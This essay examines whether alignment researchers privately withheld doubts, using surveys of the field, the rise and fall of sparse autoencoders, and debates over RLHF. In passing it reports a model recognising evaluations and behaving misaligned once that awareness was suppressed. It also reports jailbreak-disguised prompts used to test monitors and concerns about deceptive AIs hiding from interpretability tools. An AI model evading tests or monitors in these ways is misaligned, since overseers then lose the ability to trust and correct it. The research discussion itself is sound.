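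AE Studio calls such results examples of a false consensus effect, but on capabilities people made the opposite error, since most held the tolerant view and thought they were in the minority.

Respondents also overestimated how highly their peers rated intelligence compared with a strong work ethic or the ability to collaborate. Berg and colleagues say alignment researchers overestimated this by a factor of about 2.5. In the joint write-up, however, that figure is for effective altruists, and the alignment researchers' error is smaller.

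### Doubts about whether the field is on track

Most respondents doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, with "somewhat disagree" the most common answer. They also thought existing agendas left much of the space of plausible approaches unexplored.

AE Studio also asked respondents to predict their peers' views on this, but neither write-up discusses whether they expected their peers to have the same doubts. In the closest result AE Studio does discuss, respondents thought their peers were more pessimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they really were. The two statements differ, since someone can expect significant progress and still think it will fall short of a solution. But this result suggests that if respondents misjudged the field's pessimism, they overestimated it, whereas the charge of pluralistic ignorance requires that they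 underestimated it.

The omission is also weak evidence that researchers did not greatly overestimate their peers' satisfaction with existing approaches. AE Studio wants more people to work on neglected approaches, so evidence of a large overestimate would have helped its case a great deal. It drew attention to several other errors and would probably have mentioned this one too.

Doubting that the field is on track is different from doubting an agenda. A researcher might work on interpretability because it seems the best available option, while expecting that it won't be enough. This isn't insincere, and researchers don't have to hide it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had been saying publicly for years that the field was nowhere near a solution.

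AE Studio also suspects that interpretability and evaluations are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, and that the field has settled on them too early. If researchers were following prestige against their own judgement, that would be close to preference falsification. But respondents rated these two agendas highest on an anonymous form, where they had little prestige to gain, and AE Studio did not ask for their reasons.

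In answers to open questions, respondents complained that the community was small and insular, that a few leading thinkers had too much influence, and that the field lacked ways to correct its mistakes. Doubts could go unheard in such conditions. AE Studio had a language model summarise these answers and then picked out the points it considered most important, so it is hard to tell how many people made each complaint.

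AE Studio has been open about its interest in the results. It wrote that the neglected approaches it favours would probably fall into the unpopular "theory" category, and that its results supported pursuing them. The finding on capabilities also served its interest. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for methods that make AI systems both safer and more capable, and researchers may be more willing to work on such methods if they learn that their peers object less than they thought. Publishing the data limits how far this interest could have distorted the results, but AE Studio still chose the questions and decided which answers to emphasise.

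AE Studio has since used the survey in its publicity. According to its website, under 10% of alignment researchers expect existing methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. A copy from March 2026 on Longterm Wiki's *AE Studio* page links the figure to the 2024 survey and describes the respondents as "top alignment researchers". The respondents were about 125 volunteers, most of whom had been in the field for less than two years, but the website's claim is about the whole profession in the present tense. People who read such claims may misjudge what their colleagues believe even if nobody has hidden their doubts.

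### Gaps that come from the survey itself

The NLP Metasurvey had asked respondents to estimate what percentage of a defined group would agree with a statement. AE Studio's respondents instead rated how strongly they agreed that the community believed something. Their ratings can reflect how sure they are about the majority view, rather than how strongly the average member holds it.

A survey can show a gap between what researchers believe and what they think their peers believe even when nobody has misjudged their peers. Suppose 60% of researchers somewhat agree with a statement, 40% somewhat disagree, and all of them know these figures. On a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", their average opinion is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. When asked whether the community believes the statement, they might all choose "strongly agree" because a clear majority does. The average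 answer would then be 5, which is 1.8 points above the average opinion.

The question about intelligence may have had a similar problem. It was about which single quality does most to make a person effective. Suppose 40% of the community chose intelligence and no other quality came close. If respondents could also give only one answer when predicting their peers' choices, and all of them were perfectly informed, they would all have named intelligence. The predicted share would then have been 100%, two and a half times the true figure.

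This kind of exaggeration pushes predictions further towards the majority's side, so it can't explain why respondents put their peers on the wrong side, as they did on AGI within five years and apparently on capabilities. If respondents had known that most of their peers rejected the statements on capabilities, the format should have led them to overestimate how many did.

But "the community as a whole believes" can also refer to a group's official position or norms rather than the views of its average member. For example, it is correct to say that the Catholic Church believes contraception is wrong, although in many countries most Catholics use it. A respondent who said that the alignment community opposes advancing capabilities may have been describing a norm that its leading figures had promoted, while knowing that many researchers ignored it. AE Studio would have ruled this out if it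 had asked how many of the other respondents would agree. It did suggest that a future version of the survey should let people predict the whole distribution of answers.

Some respondents may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. This could explain some of the rest, such as the predicted lukewarm response to multidisciplinary work and perhaps the gap on making significant progress before AGI.

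An unrepresentative sample can create a gap even if the questions are perfect. Respondents try to predict what the field thinks, but the survey compares their predictions with what the sample thinks. The measured gap is therefore the sum of a real error and a sampling error:

measured gap = (mean prediction − field's share) + (field's share − sample's share)

Suppose 50% of the field agrees with a statement, but only 30% of survey respondents do. If respondents correctly predict 50%, the first bracket is zero and the second is 20, so they appear to be wrong by 20 points. An unrepresentative sample can also hide a real error. If 30% of the field and 50% of respondents agree, a prediction of 50% is 20 points too high, but the two brackets cancel and the prediction appears correct. Chance adds error too, since even a random sample of 125 people would have a margin of error of about plus or minus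 9 points on a statement that splits the field evenly.

Something like this may have happened in the other half of AE Studio's project. The effective altruists in its sample rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare (an average of 3.84 out of 5), but they predicted that their community would put it near the top (an average prediction of 4.43). AE Studio presented this as the community misjudging its own views.

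A commenter with data from much larger surveys of effective altruists disagreed. Those surveys included over 500 people working at effective altruist organisations and over 800 doing direct work on the movement's causes, and both groups gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity. AE Studio's respondents had therefore predicted roughly what the larger surveys found. If those surveys were right, the respondents knew their community well and AE Studio's sample was unusual.

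AE Studio replied that the surveys had asked different questions. Its own survey asked how promising each cause was, so a respondent could rate them all highly, whereas the larger surveys asked about priorities for resources. The commenter accepted that this might explain part of the difference, but did not see how active members could find global health more promising than AI risk while giving it lower priority. They did not resolve the disagreement, although AE Studio later changed its heading, replacing a reference to "lukewarm" views with a statement that effective altruists were not "collectively aligned".

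Nobody has a much larger survey of alignment researchers to compare with the other half, so a similar distortion there would be harder to notice. Such a distortion is most likely in the answers about multidisciplinary work. The person who abandoned the form had no interest in many of its questions, and much of it consisted of personality tests. People who finish such a form for an AI survey are presumably more enthusiastic than average about bringing psychology and other disciplines into alignment, so the field's actual support may be closer to the lukewarm response that respondents predicted.

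A junior-heavy sample would more plausibly have made the gap on capabilities look smaller than it was. Published researchers were less likely than the others to support a pause, which suggests they were, if anything, more relaxed about capabilities. A sample with more of them might have rejected the two statements by a larger margin.

### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about risks from AI and how to use the field's resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for people it regards as leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

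Respondents chose up to three sub-fields, from a list of 14, that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

The question was about where to add resources, so this result doesn't necessarily show a loss of faith in technical research. Someone who considers technical research the most important work might still prefer to put new money elsewhere, because technical research already gets more than other areas. In memos written for the summit, attendees also broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money, which is another reason not to ask for more funding. There were also so few respondents, each choosing three of 14 options, that a handful of different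 answers could have changed the ranking considerably.

Respondents also rated whether the community should direct more or less effort towards various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on people using AI to seize power had the most support, at +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more. Work on AI systems themselves taking over, the problem that most alignment research addresses, scored −0.14, which surprised the organisers given the audience. Most of the opposition came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

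In the comments, one critic argued that the choice of attendees and reading material had produced the result. According to the critic, the organisers had invited people whose views resembled those of people in a few shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford, and had put memos by prominent figures calling for more work on human takeovers high on the reading list. They had then polled the attendees and presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

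An organiser agreed the group leaned that way, but thought the critic had overstated the effect of the reading. The organisers recommended some memos at the start but soon began ordering memos by attendees' votes, and some of their recommendations did poorly. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any memos, but didn't have full data on this.

Another commenter listed five schools of thought, including MIRI's, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning, whose members cared about existential risk but fitted poorly into the dominant group. One attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented at the summit. The commenter said it would be more useful to check whether the summit had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school.

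The critic of the invitations had a simpler explanation for the negative score on AI takeover. Some respondents might have thought they were being asked which areas should grow, and supported nearly all of them. Others might have imagined dividing a fixed budget, where supporting one area means opposing another. Mixing these two kinds of answers could easily produce an average of −0.14.

If the critic is right about the invitations and the memos, the survey process could lead researchers who disagree to overestimate how isolated they are. A few prominent people would recommend a view, a sympathetic group would read their arguments and agree, and readers of the published survey might conclude that the field's leaders had reached a consensus independently. The published comments partly countered this, since anyone who scrolled down could read the objections.

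The memos also show attendees disagreeing about a major alignment strategy, the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Some took it seriously, while others questioned whether it amounted to anything more than building superintelligence and hoping for the best. The doubters had circulated their doubts in writing among influential colleagues, so at least in that group the doubts were not hidden.

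The summit's results also offer a rough check on one of AE Studio's. Only 22% of the summit's respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, a little under five years away, and their median date for an even chance was 2033. The definition was demanding: AI had to be able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based work alone. Still, most of this more senior group did not expect AGI within five years either, even though they answered two years later and after a great deal of progress in AI. This makes it more likely that AE Studio's respondents really had overestimated how many of their peers expected AGI so soon, and less likely that their own view was unusual in 2024.

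### CaML's polls and the split over interpretability

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) is a research organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In 2026 it asked 14 named researchers to rate contested statements about alignment privately, on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. It then added one more poll and opened them all to anyone on the EA Forum. The 15 public polls received 1,444 votes, or about 96 each, so far fewer than 1,444 people voted.

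On the forum, 84% of voters agreed with the statement "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". The panel was divided, with an average of only +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought that AI systems would manage this only under strong training pressure or with a lot of control over how their successors were trained, and that reasonable precautions would prevent it. Another expected a continuing arms race between the tools and the models.

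CaML asked people to vote according to how likely they thought each statement was, considering roughly the next two years unless the statement gave a different timeframe. So 84% agreement means that 84% of voters thought the statement more likely true than not. A voter who thought it 55% likely counted as agreeing.

Most forum voters therefore doubted, at least mildly, that interpretability, a popular agenda, would work in the case that worries people most, an AI system that is actively trying to deceive its operators. They could doubt this without thinking interpretability is worthless, because it could still help to find ordinary faults or study models that are not hiding anything. Their doubt was easy to find, since the polls and many of the voters' comments were on a public page.

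The panel is a poor stand-in for alignment researchers, so its difference from the forum is weak evidence that experts know something the wider community doesn't. The EA Forum version of CaML's report describes most of the panel's members as focused on "s-risk", the risk of futures with astronomical amounts of suffering. Howie Lempel objected in the comments that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of digital systems, and that at least two others had a strong focus on suffering. He thought nobody would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. CaML accepted the criticism and promised to make the point clearer at the top. The LessWrong version mentions the panel's leanings only in a list of caveats near the end.

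As one would expect from the skew, panellists tended to agree that extra work on s-risk is more important than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while forum voters tended to disagree (−1.2). Both groups doubted that s-risk research was on track. Only three of 73 forum voters agreed that it was, none strongly. S-risk research is a small specialism, though, so these answers are weak evidence about doubts in the larger agendas.

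Some of the wording was also ambiguous. One commenter complained that his answers to some of the questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. CaML acknowledged that people had read words such as "suffering" and "neglected" differently. This would be a bigger problem in a prediction question, where respondents have to guess both what their peers think and how their peers will read the statement.

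Neither of the 2026 surveys asked respondents to predict their peers' answers, so neither can measure a perception gap. The 84% who doubted interpretability tools might have thought they were a small minority, or might have known that nearly everyone agreed with them, and the votes would have been the same. The difference between the panel and the forum doesn't measure a perception gap either, because it compares what two groups believe, and neither group was trying to guess the other's answers.

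When CaML launched the polls, it said that many people it had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. At least some of them must have been wrong about their peers, which was a good reason to ask voters to guess what others believed. CaML didn't ask, so the results can't show who was wrong or by how much.

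## Interpretability and sparse autoencoders: doubts that were published early

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, alignment researchers rated interpretability among the most promising kinds of work and knew that their peers did too. About a year later, a leading interpretability team announced that it was moving on from its favourite tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), after disappointing results. Critics had been attacking interpretability under their own names since before SAEs became popular, and the researchers who cut back their work on SAEs say that experiments changed their minds. Both points weigh against reading this quick change as a sign that many people working on interpretability had lost faith long before anyone said so.

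### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word in the text. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. Each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and the model can keep the concepts separate as long as only a few are present at once.

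An SAE is a separate, simple neural network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, which gives the strength of each feature and consists mostly of zeros. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

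loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activation perfectly with the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, for a total of 7, or with the third alone at strength 5. The sparsity penalty favours the third feature because the total is lower, so a researcher would conclude that the model was representing one concept. If the model had combined two concepts, the SAE's shorter description would be wrong.

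Real SAEs are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation. These SAEs had 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and label the feature.

### What SAEs promised, and how they spread

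With a complete and accurate set of labels, a safety team could search a model's concepts for any related to deception or dangerous abilities. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called this idea "enumerative safety". A more modest hope was that SAEs would give researchers a cleaner way to detect or change one behaviour, even if much of the model remained poorly understood.

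Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, developed SAEs for language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of their rapid rise to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. Anthropic also attracted attention in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified the corresponding feature. By April 2024, the Google DeepMind team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

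### The critics of 2023 and 2024

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence in early 2023, before the excitement about SAEs began. He complained that engineers hardly ever used interpretability tools in real applications. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, screened out forbidden content simply by measuring how similar a picture was to a list of banned concepts. Casper also thought researchers relied on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and judged interpretability results more leniently than results from other methods.

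In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* rejected most of the reasons people gave for expecting interpretability to make AI safe. He considered enumerative safety "doomed from the start" because a feature isn't dangerous in itself. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just recognise guns. Dangerous behaviour, such as hacking or flattering users, comes from many harmless parts working together. Segerie also doubted that dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, would achieve Anthropic's goals. He wrote this about two months before Anthropic published the results that set off the boom in SAE research.

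Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At the end of one advanced training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about it. He admitted he had steered too many people towards the subject himself, and had originally taken it up because it suited his mathematical background, "without asking too many questions". In one heading, he asked whether the emperor had no clothes, an allusion to the best-known story about pluralistic ignorance. But he did not claim that other researchers secretly agreed with him.

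The replies were substantial and mostly came from well-known people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. But he accepted that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended his company's work as a bet on creating new abilities that other alignment methods could use. Ryan Greenblatt was closer to Segerie's view. He thought mechanistic interpretability would have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful and was nowhere near doing so, though he had some sympathy for Anthropic's approach.

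Casper returned to the subject in May 2024, at the height of enthusiasm for SAEs, with ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. When the paper came out, he judged that it had achieved three. He wrote that it contained "brilliant experiments" but no evidence that SAEs could beat existing methods at a practical task. He also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or using safety research to improve its image. Some commenters thought this too harsh, since Anthropic had said openly that much work remained. LessWrong's moderators nevertheless promoted the post to a wider readership.

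Neither critic seems to have become an outcast. Nanda and Casper both commented on Segerie's draft, and LessWrong later included the post in its selection of the best of 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems, has a section on the flaws of SAEs. It came out in January 2025, two months before DeepMind's announcement. Casper wrote it with Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and others, so its co-authors included people at the companies that had done most to develop SAEs.

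### DeepMind's test

Nobody has a true list of the concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who all worked on or with DeepMind's interpretability team, published the results of an indirect test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard safety problems, they should already make some practical task easier.

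The team chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For comparison they used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The SAE-based detectors used the strengths of just one or a few features. The team expected this restriction to help, because a detector that uses so few features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

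The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different sources and disguised with different jailbreaks. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in its training set and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

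To find out why, the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by at most 0.0024 on familiar prompts but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs had evidently discarded information that the detector needed.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped improve the data. By looking at the SAE features that best separated the two sets of prompts, the team discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar differences before training the final detectors. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks. But Smith and colleagues suspected they could have found the problem without SAEs, since another group had done something similar with simpler methods.

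They were also unsure what the failure meant. "Harmful intent" may be a loose human category that doesn't correspond to any small set of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE could fail the test. They wrote that these results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also had disappointing results on tasks such as steering a model's behaviour or making it forget what it had learned, and the few successes mostly came from narrow or contrived settings.

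Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda from DeepMind's interpretability team, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones across many data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They found no consistent advantage for the SAE probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "now substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

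DeepMind's team decided to set aside basic research on SAEs, at least in the short term. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but said they would still use them to investigate puzzling behaviour.

### From disappointment to "pragmatic" interpretability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) used DeepMind's decision as part of a broader attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. They contrasted that decision with an essay published a month later by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In passages quoted in the forum post *SAE vs. RepE*, they called the returns from interpretability over the past decade "roughly nonexistent". They preferred representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons at once and which Hendrycks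 had helped to develop. *SAE vs. RepE* questioned why researchers should have to choose between the two methods, and a commenter listed several known flaws of SAEs that newer designs had at least partly fixed.

The newsletter version of their article also exaggerated DeepMind's retreat by reporting that the company was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The version on the AI Frontiers website correctly refers to sparse autoencoders.

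Sympathetic researchers were also frank about the lack of results. The Stanford professor Christopher Potts calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas, but in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) he conceded that he still had no AI safety success story to point to. He wrote this for a meeting that Anthropic had co-organised, and published the draft. He also said that everyone in the field was used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. If he is right, a doubter in 2025 would have found it hard to believe they were alone.

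In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now started from a concrete safety problem, tried the simplest methods first and measured progress by whether they worked. The team's main example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found that direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

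Ngo objected that people who choose research for its foreseeable impact tend to miss the most important discoveries, much as he had argued against Segerie two years earlier. Others have since developed this into a criticism of the whole pragmatic programme. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the EA Forum, researchers who judge interpretability by its performance on tasks will keep whatever beats the baseline and drop work that might have led to understanding.

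### Random baselines, and what SAEs may still be good for

DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful. To find out whether the features were real, other researchers checked how well the usual quality metrics could tell a good SAE from a meaningless one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose internal weights they had replaced with random numbers. The activations of such models should contain no learned concepts. A language model labelled the SAE features, and the researchers tested the labels. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained models. The scores did not reflect one difference the researchers found. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, which may be a sign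 of more abstract concepts, whereas features from random models mostly kept responding to one word or a few.

Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse, using real language models but partly random SAEs. They fixed the encoder at random values in one version and the decoder in another. In a third, they let the feature directions change during training, but only within a limited distance of their random starting points. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four common measures.

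| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was at right angles to its starting point. These SAEs could therefore learn a fair amount, so their good scores don't prove that trained SAEs have learned nothing. The scores do show that an SAE can do well on the standard measures without having found the model's own concepts.

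In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each SAE recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%, and in the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%. The choice of design evidently matters a great deal, which gives some support to the view that better SAEs are possible.

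Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the successes and failures of SAEs are compatible. SAEs may be a poor choice when the concept is already known, because a simple probe trained on labelled examples will usually do better. But nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, and SAEs can help find one. DeepMind's experience fits this account, since its SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent but revealed a flaw in the data that the team hadn't been looking for. Nanda's team reached much the same view of SAEs in December 2025. So by 2026 some critics and defenders of SAEs agreed on a limited use for them, well short of the complete inventory of a model's concepts that enumerative safety would require.

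### Doubt withheld and doubt formed later

A researcher who gave up on SAEs in 2025 may have doubted them all along and kept quiet, or may have believed in them until the results came in. Only the first would fit pluralistic ignorance, and the two are hard to tell apart afterwards because people tend to remember their past selves as wiser than they were. The best evidence of withheld doubt would be a private message or note from before 2025. The next best would be a clear statement by someone who worked on SAEs that they had doubted them at a particular time and told nobody. No such statement appears to have been published.

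DeepMind's team has written a good deal about its mistakes, but only after the fact. In the December 2025 post, they wrote that "in hindsight" they had made significant tactical errors, chiefly by spending much of 2024 improving technical scores without checking whether the SAEs were useful for anything. They also wrote that in 2024 they "would certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as the awareness of being tested. In the March 2025 results, they described being surprised that the SAEs lost. These recollections could be mistaken, but the team had little to gain from exaggerating how wrong it had been.

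In the post's acknowledgements, the team thanked Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, for many long discussions and for being right about many of these points well before the team was. It also thanked Casper, Greenblatt, Potts and others who had made the same points earlier. These people had told the team about their doubts but had not convinced it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, came closest to admitting that he had kept quiet. After DeepMind's announcement in March 2025, he wrote that he should have published more of his views instead of leaving them in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". But those views were about which practical tasks would make a good test of interpretability. He thought that researchers had chosen badly, and that DeepMind's detection task had never been a promising one for interpretability. Publishing this criticism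 earlier would have made the negative results look less damaging to SAEs.

In the same discussion, Marks said that he had always treated SAEs as an imperfect way of sorting activations into groups, and had never counted on enumerative safety. He had not fully realised that many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs because they hoped for it. He had assumed his colleagues' hopes were as modest as his own, a mistake closer to a false consensus effect than to pluralistic ignorance.

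Hendrycks, by contrast, suspects that many people kept quiet. In a comment thanking Nanda for the December 2025 post, he wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." If so, newcomers would have heard mainly from the people who stayed. But Hendrycks gave no names or numbers, and people who leave quietly may have changed their minds only shortly before leaving. Another commenter had announced his move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year earlier, but said he had struggled to explain his reasons concretely. An announcement that vague is easy to overlook, even if the writer holds nothing back.

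Opinion also changed quickly, which could be a sign of hidden doubts, but several independent negative results within a few months could have changed it just as quickly even if everyone had sincerely believed in SAEs until then. In the threshold example in the first section, one additional speaker was enough to bring a whole group's hidden doubts into the open, and Garriga-Alonso does describe DeepMind's post as the turning point. But he also describes growing discontent before it, including the results of Heap and colleagues and a decision by Lee Sharkey's group to abandon SAEs for theoretical reasons.

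The simpler account is that the doubts were public and the agenda grew anyway, but this doesn't explain why people ignored the critics for so long. Deference is a likely reason. Hendrycks blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whose team helped invent the method, and Segerie's students had little basis for disagreeing with the experts who had drawn them in. That would be herd behaviour rather than pluralistic ignorance, because the followers would have expressed sincere enthusiasm even in an anonymous survey.

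Some SAE researchers may have privately agreed with Casper in 2024 and said nothing. None have admitted it, but that is only weak evidence that none agreed, since people have little reason to admit that they spent a year on work they didn't believe in. Nobody at the time asked SAE researchers in an anonymous survey whether they thought the method would work and how many of their colleagues thought so.

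Since then, any pressure to conform may have shifted from supporting SAEs to dismissing them. Garriga-Alonso says people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else, which he considers an overcorrection. He still thinks SAEs are promising, though he admits they did not help at all in his own research. A young researcher who agrees with him may now find it harder to say so than a sceptic did in 2024.

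## Training from human feedback: Richard Ngo's 2026 account of criticism withheld

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alignment researchers, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed it as a first step towards supervising very capable AI systems. Critics say its main effect was to make AI more useful and so speed up its development. In *What Just Happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (August 2026), Richard Ngo blamed this outcome partly on the field's fear of criticising powerful people. Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and later at OpenAI, and he describes his own behaviour as well as other people's. His account is good evidence that people held back criticism of AI companies and their leaders, but doubts about RLHF itself were in print years earlier.

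### Why RLHF counted as alignment research

In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Further training then adjusts the original model towards answers that score well.

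Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works only if people can tell which answer is better, and they may not be able to judge the work of a system that knows far more than they do. Around 2018, researchers had three main proposals for helping the judges. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted to combine many AI systems that each imitate a person. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Jan Leike proposed using AI assistants, themselves trained on human feedback, to help people evaluate the next system. RLHF was supposed to be the simple version that these methods would improve.

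Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, publicly raised the main technical doubt about it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by his decision to work on the method between 2017 and 2020. But he expected simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps prove unworkable, because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate and because an AI system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He also told readers not to assume that progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

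Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, liked an early RLHF paper in which OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise text. They measured how hard they could push it towards high scores before the results got worse. A commenter on Ngo's post quoted Yudkowsky explaining that he had admired this measurement, which isn't the same as endorsing RLHF. Ngo still called the praise surprising and useful evidence. He said it might move him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly, rather than a predictable mistake.

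### The dispute over what RLHF did to the pace of AI

Christiano published his defence, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF didn't matter much commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this and commented that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

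Ngo sides with Habryka. His main evidence is OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. This is a fair test of Christiano's claim only if the larger model had been trained to imitate good answers. Ngo says it had, but the sentence he quotes from the announcement refers to it only as GPT-3. The researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that the result probably exaggerates the benefit, because InstructGPT had been trained to please those particular judges. Ngo later accepted that this could bring the figure "a long way down". His remaining complaint is that Christiano discussed the effects of RLHF without mentioning the result.

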